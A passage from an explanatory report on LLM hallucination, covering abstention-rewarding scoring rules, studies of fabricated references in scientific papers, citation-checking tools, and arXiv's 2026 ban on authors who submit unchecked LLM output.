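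The incentive argument is plausible, but its last step is an inference. Kalai and colleagues show that benchmarks reward guessing. They do not measure how much companies adjust their models to raise benchmark scores, or how many hallucinations result.

### Scoring that makes abstention worthwhile

The simplest remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the probability of being right is q, the average score for answering is

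q − L(1 − q)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an error loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. A guess with probability q of being correct has an average score greater than zero only if q is greater than t = L/(1 + L). With an error penalty of 3, the threshold t is 75%. At 60% confidence, a guess therefore scores less than abstaining, with an average of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6.

| Penalty for an error | Answer only above | Average score for a guess at 60% |
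| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

An evaluator can also give 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error, and the best strategy stays the same. With t = 0.75, abstaining earns 0.75, while a guess at 60% confidence earns 0.6 on average.

Penalties for errors are an old idea, but evaluators have usually applied them without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which evaluators state in the question how they will score errors and abstentions. A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain more readily when the penalty is high. Stating the penalty matters because the right one depends on the use. For example, misstating a lift's capacity is dangerous, whereas guessing an acronym wrongly is only a nuisance. They would apply open rubrics to the benchmarks that companies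 already compete on, because an extra hallucination test would have little influence alongside dozens of tests that reward guessing.

Scoring a model only on its calibration would not discourage false answers. A model that gives only wrong answers is perfectly calibrated if it assigns 0% confidence to each, but readers who ignore the confidence figures would still be misled.

### Comparing two answers

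In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four models to see whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt it. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, independently, then received both answers and judged whether they agreed. It gave the user the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. This check is a simpler relative of semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of more answers.

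| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The error rates here come from subtracting the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding. The check cut errors by 10 to 32 percentage points, but it also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A company that cared mainly about its rank on an accuracy leaderboard would leave the check out.

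When the stated error penalty was 1, the check raised the scores of all four models, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. It also helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but the procedure was different. Under that rubric the models were never supposed to abstain, so they picked the better of their two answers. The result therefore shows that a safeguard that adapts to the stakes improves scores under open rubrics, but abstaining still lowers accuracy.

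Stating the rule helped even without the check. GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the evaluators applied the penalty without mentioning it in the question, and 0.18 when they mentioned it. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Yet the models remained overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Comparing two answers can only catch errors that differ between them. If a model gives the same wrong date twice, for instance because it learned the date from a mistaken source, the comparison will not detect the error.

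Moon tested whether much smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, follow a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding the instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have increased it. These models responded to the wording of the prompt and hardly at all to the stakes. The four commercial models did abstain more as the penalty rose, so Moon's result may not extend to them, but it does show that a high abstention rate alone is not evidence that a model abstains according to how likely it is to be right.

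### Whether the problem is inherent

Kalai and colleagues call hallucination an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider it the expected result of sampling from a statistical model that encodes neither reference to the world nor truth conditions. On their account, an LLM draws true and false continuations from the same distribution, and its statements match the facts only when the probabilities of the text happen to match them or an outside mechanism intervenes. They do not think that making models larger changes this.

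The two sides nearly agree about pretraining. Theorem 1 also implies that a model trained only to predict text will state falsehoods wherever the text does not settle the facts. The sides disagree about whether further training can teach the model when to stop making claims.

The theorem cannot settle that, because it covers only calibrated models, and a model that learns to abstain need not be calibrated in the theorem's sense. It is also not very informative about open-ended requests such as "suggest an experiment", where there may be so many valid answers that |V|/|E| is large. The result on singletons assumes that right answers are random, that each fact has one wording, and that users' questions resemble those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the wording varies, the questions differ or the training text contains falsehoods. But there may be fewer errors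 if facts are partly predictable from other facts.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply to the incentive argument. They say that a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, cannot withhold an answer because it must always produce another token. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens. They accept that a model can learn to produce such replies, and GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Their stronger objection is that a token's probability reflects how common similar text is, so the model has no sound basis for deciding when to abstain.

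Experiments mostly suggest that language models carry some information about whether their answers are right. In Steyvers' experiments, the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Moon had 12 versions of small open models answer every question, and they got 35% to 61% right. Moon then asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used known answers to convert the response into a probability, and kept only the answers above 50%. On average this kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. The method did not always work on new material. When Moon set the conversion on one collection of questions and applied it to another, with a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than abstaining on every question.

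Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend an external checker, which they call a Licensing Oracle. It compares a model's claim with a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails this check. In their tests it blocked every false answer. Such a checker can be very reliable where a store of facts exists, but a new scientific result will not be in the store yet.

Some critics mean more by "access to truth" than a useful error signal. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that current models do not represent propositions as things that can be true or false. By that standard, a model could abstain whenever it should and still lack access to truth. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors base their concern about plausible text on a comparison with human judgment. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) shares the concern but rejects the comparison.

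The incentive view depends on three claims: that models carry a usable signal of their own errors, that training can connect this signal to abstention, and that developers will accept lower accuracy scores in return for fewer false statements. The first has good support. On the second, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. But learned abstention can be fragile. Moon trained a small model until it answered only 1% of questions at a 75% threshold, and adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt brought the share it answered back up to more than 93%.

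Even if a model always answered "I don't know" when it lacked a fact, a scientist who needed an obscure reference missing from the model would still have to look it up elsewhere.

Published rates suggest that developers can do a good deal to reduce wrong answers but have not eliminated them. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all models from the first half of 2026 that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, so its 86% amounts to wrong answers on about 37% of all questions. All three models generate text by predicting tokens, so differences in training are a likelier explanation for the wide gap than token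 prediction alone.

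## References to papers that do not exist

Galactica, the scientific LLM whose public demo Meta withdrew in November 2022, generated its references from memory. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented it as a better way to access the scientific literature than a search engine, because a model could store and combine scientific knowledge as well as point to it. Scientific papers made up 83% of its 106 billion training tokens. The training text gave each citation as the cited paper's title and an author's surname, between start and end markers.

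To get a reference, a user typed a passage followed by the opening marker. Galactica then predicted a title token by token, as it predicted any other text, without consulting a list of papers. Taylor and colleagues had also tried giving every paper a code instead of a title. They chose titles, which made citations more accurate than codes did but made the smaller models more likely to invent papers, since a title is ordinary text that a model can compose.

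When given the name of a machine-learning method or dataset, the largest version of Galactica cited the paper that introduced it 51.9% of the time, compared with 30.9% for the best search system tested. Given a passage from a real preprint, Galactica predicted the next reference 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for search. Although both kinds of error count as wrong in the accuracy scores, a search system that fails returns some other real paper, while Galactica could return a title that nobody had written.

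*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that the team called the demo's withdrawal a pause and kept the models available to researchers who asked for them.

An invented reference looks right because each part is probable given the others. The title suits the topic, the authors work in the field, and the journal publishes such papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found a published paper that cites "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback". The reference lists three authors, a well-known journal, a volume and page numbers, but the article does not exist and the link leads to an unrelated paper.

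A working DOI, the permanent code that identifies an article, doesn't prove that a reference is real. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on mental health and invented 35 of its 176 references. It supplied DOIs for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of these led to real articles on other subjects. Earlier models invented a larger share of their references. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* reports that 51% of the 732 references examined in six early studies were invented.

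### Estimating how many reached the literature

Such experiments measure what a model writes, but authors may remove invented references before anyone else sees them. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from 2020 onwards. The papers came from three preprint archives and from PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

The researchers first extracted the title from each reference. They could use the authors' source files for 60.9% of the arXiv preprints, and for the rest they used a program that recovers references from PDFs. They then searched for each title in an index built from two large research catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and accepted close matches. This step matched 95.1% of the references.

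Many of the unmatched references cited websites, reports and similar sources that such catalogues leave out. The team used GPT-4o mini to identify and remove these, which left 2.33% unmatched. They then extracted garbled titles again and repeated the search, which reduced the figure to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles and accepted a reference if the search returned a clearly matching record or if several papers consistently cited a work with that title.

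A reference that fails all these steps may still be real. It may cite an obscure book, or the software may have mangled its title, and such failures happened before ChatGPT too. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as the rate of ordinary failures and count only the excess. They use a regression, but the idea comes down to a subtraction:

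invented references ≈ N · (u − u₀)

Here N is the number of references in a given month, u is the share that matched nothing, and u₀ is the share that matched nothing before LLMs were in wide use. Suppose u₀ is 0.5% and 90 of 10,000 references now match nothing. Ordinary failures would account for 50 of them, so about 40 are invented. Each of the 90 therefore has a probability of 40/90, or 44%, of being invented, but this method can't be used to identify which ones are.

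| Collection | Papers | References | Invented share, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

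The monthly count for PubMed Central is evidently scaled up from the sample to the whole archive. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year.

Subtracting the old level works only if ordinary failures stayed about as common as before. If authors had started citing more sources that the catalogues lack, the method would count those as invented. But such a change in citing habits would hardly explain a sharp rise in four very different collections. The rise also follows LLM use. Across arXiv subfields, the rate of invented references correlated with the estimated amount of LLM-assisted writing (r = 0.44), and papers with stronger signs of LLM help had more invented references.

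The steepest increase began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors had mainly used LLMs to polish text until then, when they began to use AI search tools and research assistants that supply citations.

### Which papers contain them

Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few worthless ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references matched nothing rose by only 0.1 percentage points over the period. The share in which some references, but no more than a tenth, matched nothing rose by 3.6 points. The pattern was the same in the other collections, although on SSRN the share of badly affected papers also rose noticeably, by 2.0 points. Authors probably accept a list of suggestions that is mostly correct and don't check every item.

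Papers with invented references tend to have less experienced authors. The team compared these papers with others from the same field and time, and counted how many papers each last author had published up to 2022. For papers with invented references, that number was 62% lower on arXiv, 73% lower on SSRN and 27% lower in PubMed Central. By 2025 these authors had largely caught up in yearly output. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references than papers by large teams. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar, and a lone author has no colleague who might notice it.

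Prominent scientists get most of the undeserved credit. Author names in invented references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match anyone's publication record, so many of the names are invented too. When a name did match a real person, that person had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. The names were also somewhat more often male. A program that writes probable text would be expected to name prolific authors more often, since their names appear often in its training data. Taylor and colleagues had noticed that the smaller versions of Galactica cited popular papers too often.

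The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. If an LLM suggested many of these too, it may be shifting much more credit to such authors than the invented references alone indicate.

### What moderators and reviewers let through

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. In the rejected manuscripts from August 2025, 2.2% of references were invented, several times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderators therefore remove some invented references by rejecting papers that have other faults, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv still appeared on the site.

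Peer review removed few of the invented references that remained. When 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references were later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure may be somewhat too high, because any real but uncatalogued works among the unmatched references would also have survived. The rate of invented references was clearly lower in journals in the top tenth by impact and clearly higher in those in the bottom tenth, but in between it fluctuated from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

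Reviewers are there to judge methods and results, and a paper may list from 30 to over 100 references. Sakai and colleagues add that only someone who knows the cited topic well is likely to notice that a cited paper does not exist. A reviewer who is unsure of a title could search for it, but searching is becoming a less reliable check.

### How invented papers enter the databases

Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. If a published paper cites an invented article, that article may get its own entry, which the next person to search for the title will find. Zhao and colleagues found that entries with no real publication behind them have multiplied since 2024 in the references of all four collections.

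Sakai and colleagues describe a Google Scholar listing for a 2024 conference paper on using distracting prompts to get around an LLM's safety rules. The conference had no such paper, and they could not find one with a similar title anywhere else, yet at least two published papers cite it. Ordinary mistakes spread in the same way. An entry for a real report on safe exploration in machine learning gives the wrong arXiv number, and hundreds of later papers have copied the error.

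Sometimes a text is posted online under the invented title. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) traced one reference to an upload on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post papers. The upload had bulleted lists in place of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. Someone had posted it on the day submissions closed for the conference where the citing paper appeared, and the same profile later added 40 similar papers.

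Other software passes the errors on. *CheckIfExist* (2026) points out that reference managers, which researchers use to store and format citations, file invented entries next to real ones without warning. Research agents that take citations from contaminated databases could spread invented references faster. Future LLMs may also learn them from the open-access papers they are trained on.

An invented reference in a paper doesn't prove that the author used an LLM, because the author may have copied it from Google Scholar. Sakai and colleagues therefore oppose immediate penalties for authors, though they add that anyone who cites a nonexistent paper has not read it.

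When invented references spread, they also become harder to count. In their last step, Zhao and colleagues accept a title if several papers already cite it, so their estimate misses any invented reference that is cited widely enough.

### Why other audits give different numbers

Also in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* with a far lower count. They examined 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and found 2,810 papers with a total of 4,046 invented references. Zhao estimates about twice that many invented references for the archive in a single month.

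The main reason is probably that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the biomedical index PubMed assigns to each article. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that this excluded 23% of the references. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so its reference could enter the audit only if it carried another article's number. Most invented references are therefore likely to be in the excluded 23%.

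The test was also stricter than Zhao's. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team searched four databases for each reference that did not match its identifier, and counted it as invented only if none of them had it. They checked how many of the flagged references were invented, but not how many invented ones they missed. Zhao's figure includes every unmatched title above the old level, and nobody has confirmed each one by hand.

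The two audits' rates differ widely. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of references, given about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central in August was 0.27%. Topaz's count is best read as a minimum.

The two audits agree much better on the trend. Topaz's team found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. They too saw the sharpest rise begin in mid-2024. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two invented references. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which matters because doctors and the committees that write clinical guidelines rely on reviews. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz describes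 a paper in which 18 of 30 references were invented, and says that systematic reviews already cite some of the invented works. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

Sakai and colleagues counted the papers that contained invented references, rather than the references. They examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. Software checked only references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, comparing the titles of the cited works with four databases. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The team then checked these by hand, stopping at the first invented reference in each paper.

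Sakai and colleagues found 295 papers with at least one invented reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, 3.7% of papers had one. A paper with ten invented references counts only once in these figures, and a paper is left out if its only invented reference names a medical journal. But Sakai and colleagues also included references to real papers if at least two details, such as the authors and the page numbers, were wrong, while Zhao's method accepts those references as long as the title is right.

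Bienz and colleagues checked four high-performance computing conferences and found no invented references in the 2021 proceedings. In the 2025 proceedings, they found 38 nonexistent or reworded titles in 13 of 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers disclosed using it for citations.

GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, checked references at two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Bienz and colleagues report that it found 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 with invented references that reviewers had not flagged, and over 100 invented references in papers from NeurIPS 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the organizers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers themselves and found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 of them.

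### What automatic checkers catch

Several free programs now check reference lists. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCiteChecker*, divide the task into three steps: extracting the references from the PDF, identifying the title and other parts of each one, and searching for the title in a database. They rely on titles because authors' names and journals are often abbreviated and many references have no DOI. Their own program measures how similar two titles are with the formula

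similarity = 1 − d / L

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. A similarity of 0.9 or more counts as a match, so a title of 60 characters can contain up to six typing errors.

The rule wrongly flags a real paper when part of its title is missing. Semantic Scholar listed one paper as "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", without the last three words, "language generation tasks". An author who copies this entry omits 26 of the title's 86 characters, which lowers the similarity to about 0.70, and the program flags the reference.

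Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified each reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, wrong DOIs and papers they could not find.

| Checker | Problems caught, out of 33 | Sound references flagged, out of 71 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
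| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms matter more in practice than the table shows, because nearly a third of the test references had problems, and invented references are much rarer on arXiv, at about 39 in 10,000. If RefChecker performed there as it did in the test, it would catch 38 of those 39 but also flag about 5,050 sound references, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be for an invented paper. The test was small, and ordinary papers may well cause fewer false alarms. The simpler program that Bienz and colleagues used left about 5 to 10 references per paper to check by hand. An author can do that for one paper before submitting it, but doing it for thousands of submissions would take a conference a lot of work.

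A paper with several flags is much more likely to contain an invented reference than a paper with one. In Sakai's audit of the language-processing conferences, only 5% of papers with a single flag contained an invented reference, compared with 61% of those with four flags and all ten of those with nine or more. But about two-thirds of the affected papers had just one or two flags, so an editor who investigated only papers with many flags would miss most cases.

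A checker's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that flagged 94 of 100 references from NeurIPS 2025 that were confirmed to be invented. The test contained no real references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100. *CiteAudit* (2026) notes that most checking systems are proprietary and offers a shared set of test references for comparing them.

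Because manuscripts under review are confidential, reviewers may not be allowed to upload them to a website or use an LLM on them. HalluCiteChecker therefore runs offline and without a generative model. It checks references against stored copies of three databases that mainly cover computing and related fields, so it will flag many real references to medical or historical work unless the user adds other databases.

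Zhao and colleagues call citation checking one of the easiest problems in detecting hallucinations, because each reference is a separate item with a right answer and the catalogues already exist. But even a perfect check against these catalogues would show only that a work with the cited title exists, so a real paper that does not support the sentence citing it would still pass.

Newer models seem to invent fewer papers. Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce a wholly invented reference and failed, although its references still had extra words in the titles, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. They expect wholly invented references to disappear as models improve. But the rate of invented references that Topaz found in published papers was still rising in early 2026, perhaps because papers take months to appear, more authors use LLMs, and not all of them use the newest models or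 turn on web search.

Language models still get reference details wrong when they can search the web. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search. Each model was given the titles and author names of 931 real papers and asked for complete reference entries. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous older ones, which suggests that the models still relied heavily on memory.

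Rao and Callison-Burch tested a remedy in which a program without an LLM fetches the paper's official record from a database, and the model then corrects its entry to match. This raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3% and rarely introduced new errors. It works best when the model has already identified the right paper, because a wrong DOI will fetch an accurate record of a different work.

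## The arXiv ban and who answers for unchecked text

Publishers took no action on nearly all of the medical papers in which Topaz's team found invented references, but arXiv now suspends authors for including such references. Its policy on generative AI already made each author fully responsible for the whole paper, however they produced the text. But until recently, arXiv had no standard penalty for careless use of LLMs, Nature reported in May 2026.

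### The rule and the penalty

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty on social media on 14 May 2026. It applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that a submission's authors did not check an LLM's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, were invented references and leftover comments from the model to the author. One such comment was an offer to revise a summary the model had just written. Another was a note that the data in a table was illustrative, with a request to fill in the real numbers.

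Authors may still use LLMs to draft, edit and analyse, as long as they report any significant use. Moderators therefore only need to find something the authors would have removed if they had checked. They don't have to prove that an LLM wrote a well-edited paper, which, as The Next Web points out, current detection tools cannot do reliably.

arXiv bans an offending paper's authors from submitting for a year. After that, Dietterich wrote, arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. The blog Economist Writing Every Day objected that this is essentially a lifetime ban from posting preprints, since the point of a preprint is to share work before peer review. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder condition to CERN Courier (2026). He said arXiv would require peer review "in a number of cases", depending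 on the reason for the suspension, and would typically drop the requirement after three peer-reviewed papers.

arXiv uses an algorithm to pick out suspect papers, and readers can report papers that are already online. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm the moderators' evidence before arXiv imposes a ban. Dietterich told Nature that moderators will consider appeals. arXiv's general code of conduct is less generous, since it allows arXiv to refuse an appeal depending on the type of offence and the staff time available.

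### Whether one unchecked error discredits a paper

Dietterich wrote that evidence of unchecked output "means we can't trust anything in the paper". He told Nature that authors who miss something so simple have probably failed to check other things too.

This is most convincing when the evidence concerns the results themselves. If a table still contains a request for the real numbers, its data are invented. An invented reference is only indirect evidence about the results, because it mainly reveals how the authors work. Suppose that authors fail to check LLM text in 10% of papers, and that invented references appear in 30% of those papers but only 1% of the others, where a more careful author might have copied one from Google Scholar. The probability that a paper with an invented reference contains unchecked LLM text is then

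(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.77

Suppose also that 40% of the unchecked papers and 10% of the others have a serious error in their results, whether or not they contain an invented reference. A randomly chosen paper then has a 13% chance of such an error, and a paper with an invented reference has a 33% chance. All these numbers are made up, but they show how an invented reference can be a good reason to distrust a paper even when most papers that contain one have sound results.

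There is some evidence that manuscripts with invented references are more likely to have other faults. Zhao and colleagues found invented references several times as often in manuscripts that arXiv had rejected as in those it had accepted, even though moderators did not systematically check references.

More than 100 papers at ACL 2026 had invented references, and reviewers had approved all of them. Software flagged possible problems, and experts confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The program chairs then rejected the papers, arguing that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole paper. They did not claim that the results were wrong, but the reviewers' approval is weak evidence that the results were sound, because the same reviewers had missed the invented references. The chairs and the ACL executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission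 process.

"Can't trust anything" is therefore too strong as a claim about whether a paper is true, but easier to defend as a reason for arXiv not to host it. Moderators do not peer-review papers and have no time to find out which parts of a careless one are correct.

### Whether arXiv can enforce the rule

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply the rule at scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he notes that Zhao's estimates imply thousands of offending manuscripts a year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, he argues, authors would have little reason to change their habits.

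Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban because research has many rules and few ways to enforce them. She sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills, companies that sell places on author lists. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce a substantial portion of the low-quality AI papers. If so, a few well-chosen bans could remove many bad submissions. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, replied that banned researchers will post elsewhere. Dietterich answered that this does not justify letting them post on arXiv.

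Figures on enforcement are hard to find. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), summarizing a later Nature story, reported that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over invented references. It gave no number and may have been referring only to the announcement of the rule.

Submissions kept growing after the ban. arXiv received about 30,000 papers a month from March to July, and 40,363 in September. Nearly 300 volunteer moderators were handling about 1,000 papers a day. On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. According to Gault (2026), Dietterich said that a relatively small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv still received a record 42,152 papers in October.

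These totals are weak evidence of whether the ban works, because authors could be checking their references more carefully while also writing more papers. A better test would be to repeat Zhao's count on papers submitted after May 2026.

### Responsibility among co-authors

arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, so a ban can fall on people who never saw the offending passage. On a paper by several specialists, the statistician may not have looked at the reference list. In a team of hundreds, nobody can check everything.

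Sigurðsson accepts part of this objection. He told CERN Courier that joint responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be listed as authors. If someone added a name without permission, arXiv would generally report that person to their institution. If one member of a collaboration of thousands posted an offending paper, arXiv would let the collaboration impose the main sanction, though arXiv might also suspend that member.

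These exceptions don't help an innocent member of a team of five. The case for banning the whole team is that arXiv usually cannot tell who wrote a passage, and that senior authors could otherwise blame a student. Joint liability also gives every author a reason to look up the references, which takes little specialist knowledge. But some people lose a year of preprints because of a colleague's mistake. Records of who checked what would let arXiv divide responsibility more fairly.

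The University of Hong Kong (HKU) divided the blame differently in a case that became public in November 2025. A journal had published a paper on fertility in Hong Kong in October, after two rounds of peer review. At least 20 of its 61 references appeared not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). One listed Paul Yip, the paper's corresponding author and an associate dean at HKU, as the author of a nonexistent article. Yip said that his PhD student, the lead author, had used AI for the references without verifying them, and that he himself learned of this only after the allegations appeared online. He said the other authors had given advice and helped with data analysis.

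Yip argued that there had been no breach of academic integrity because the content was not fabricated. The journal's editorial office at first took a similar view, saying that the data, theoretical framework and core conclusion were unaffected and promising a correction. This is less plausible for the theoretical framework than for the data, because about a third of the works the paper cited did not exist.

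In December the journal retracted the paper at Yip's request. HKU's investigation confirmed that the paper contained references invented by AI, which the student had not disclosed. Yip stepped down as associate dean and left the research committees of his faculty and the university, and the student faced disciplinary procedures, according to RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025). The retraction note also acknowledged that the editorial office had failed to verify the references, according to Ngo's *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* (2025).

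HKU announced consequences for the student who had used the AI and for the professor responsible for overseeing her work. If the paper had gone to arXiv after May 2026, the co-authors who helped with the data could have been banned too.

### Errors that leave no obvious trace

An author can avoid the ban by deleting the model's comments and looking up every reference, even if the analysis is wrong. The Next Web notes that the rule will not catch plausible but incorrect claims or fabricated data. The librarian Aaron Tay adds that it will also miss real papers cited for claims they do not support.

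The ban could make invented references less useful as a warning sign. If authors start checking only what moderators look for, a clean reference list will be weaker evidence that they took care with the rest of the paper. Sigurðsson expects users to react to arXiv's measures, and says such reactions shorten the useful life of any screening tool.

None of this justifies ignoring the obvious cases. But arXiv screens only for obvious carelessness, so a paper that passes may still contain subtle errors. Those usually take an expert to find, and arXiv has never offered peer review.

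### Why an AI cannot be an author

Publication-ethics bodies decided early that authors must be human. Three months after ChatGPT appeared, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) published a position statement rejecting AI authorship because a tool cannot take responsibility for the work. An AI tool also cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright, because it is not a legal entity. COPE holds authors fully responsible for the parts that AI produced.

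The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) takes the same position. Its *Use of AI by Authors* says that authors should describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper, and that editors may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. arXiv also bars AI tools from author lists. The arXiv ban on unchecked text adds a specific penalty to a principle that journals already shared.

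Journals have mostly relied on authors to disclose their use of AI, but few visibly do. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in PNAS in February 2026) examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025 about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without requiring disclosure.

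To estimate AI use, He and Bu compared the adjectives in abstracts with those typical of human and AI writing. They treated the frequency f of each adjective w as a mixture:

f(w) = (1 − α) · h(w) + α · a(w)

Here h(w) and a(w) are the word's frequencies in human and AI text, and α is the share of AI content that best fits all the adjectives together. The method estimates this share for a group of papers but cannot identify which papers contain AI text. The share rose sharply from 2023, and its growth did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy.

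That comparison is a poor test of the policies, because most of them allow AI. Of the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% permitted AI for writing and editing. He and Bu also didn't know when the journals adopted their policies, so some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the study.

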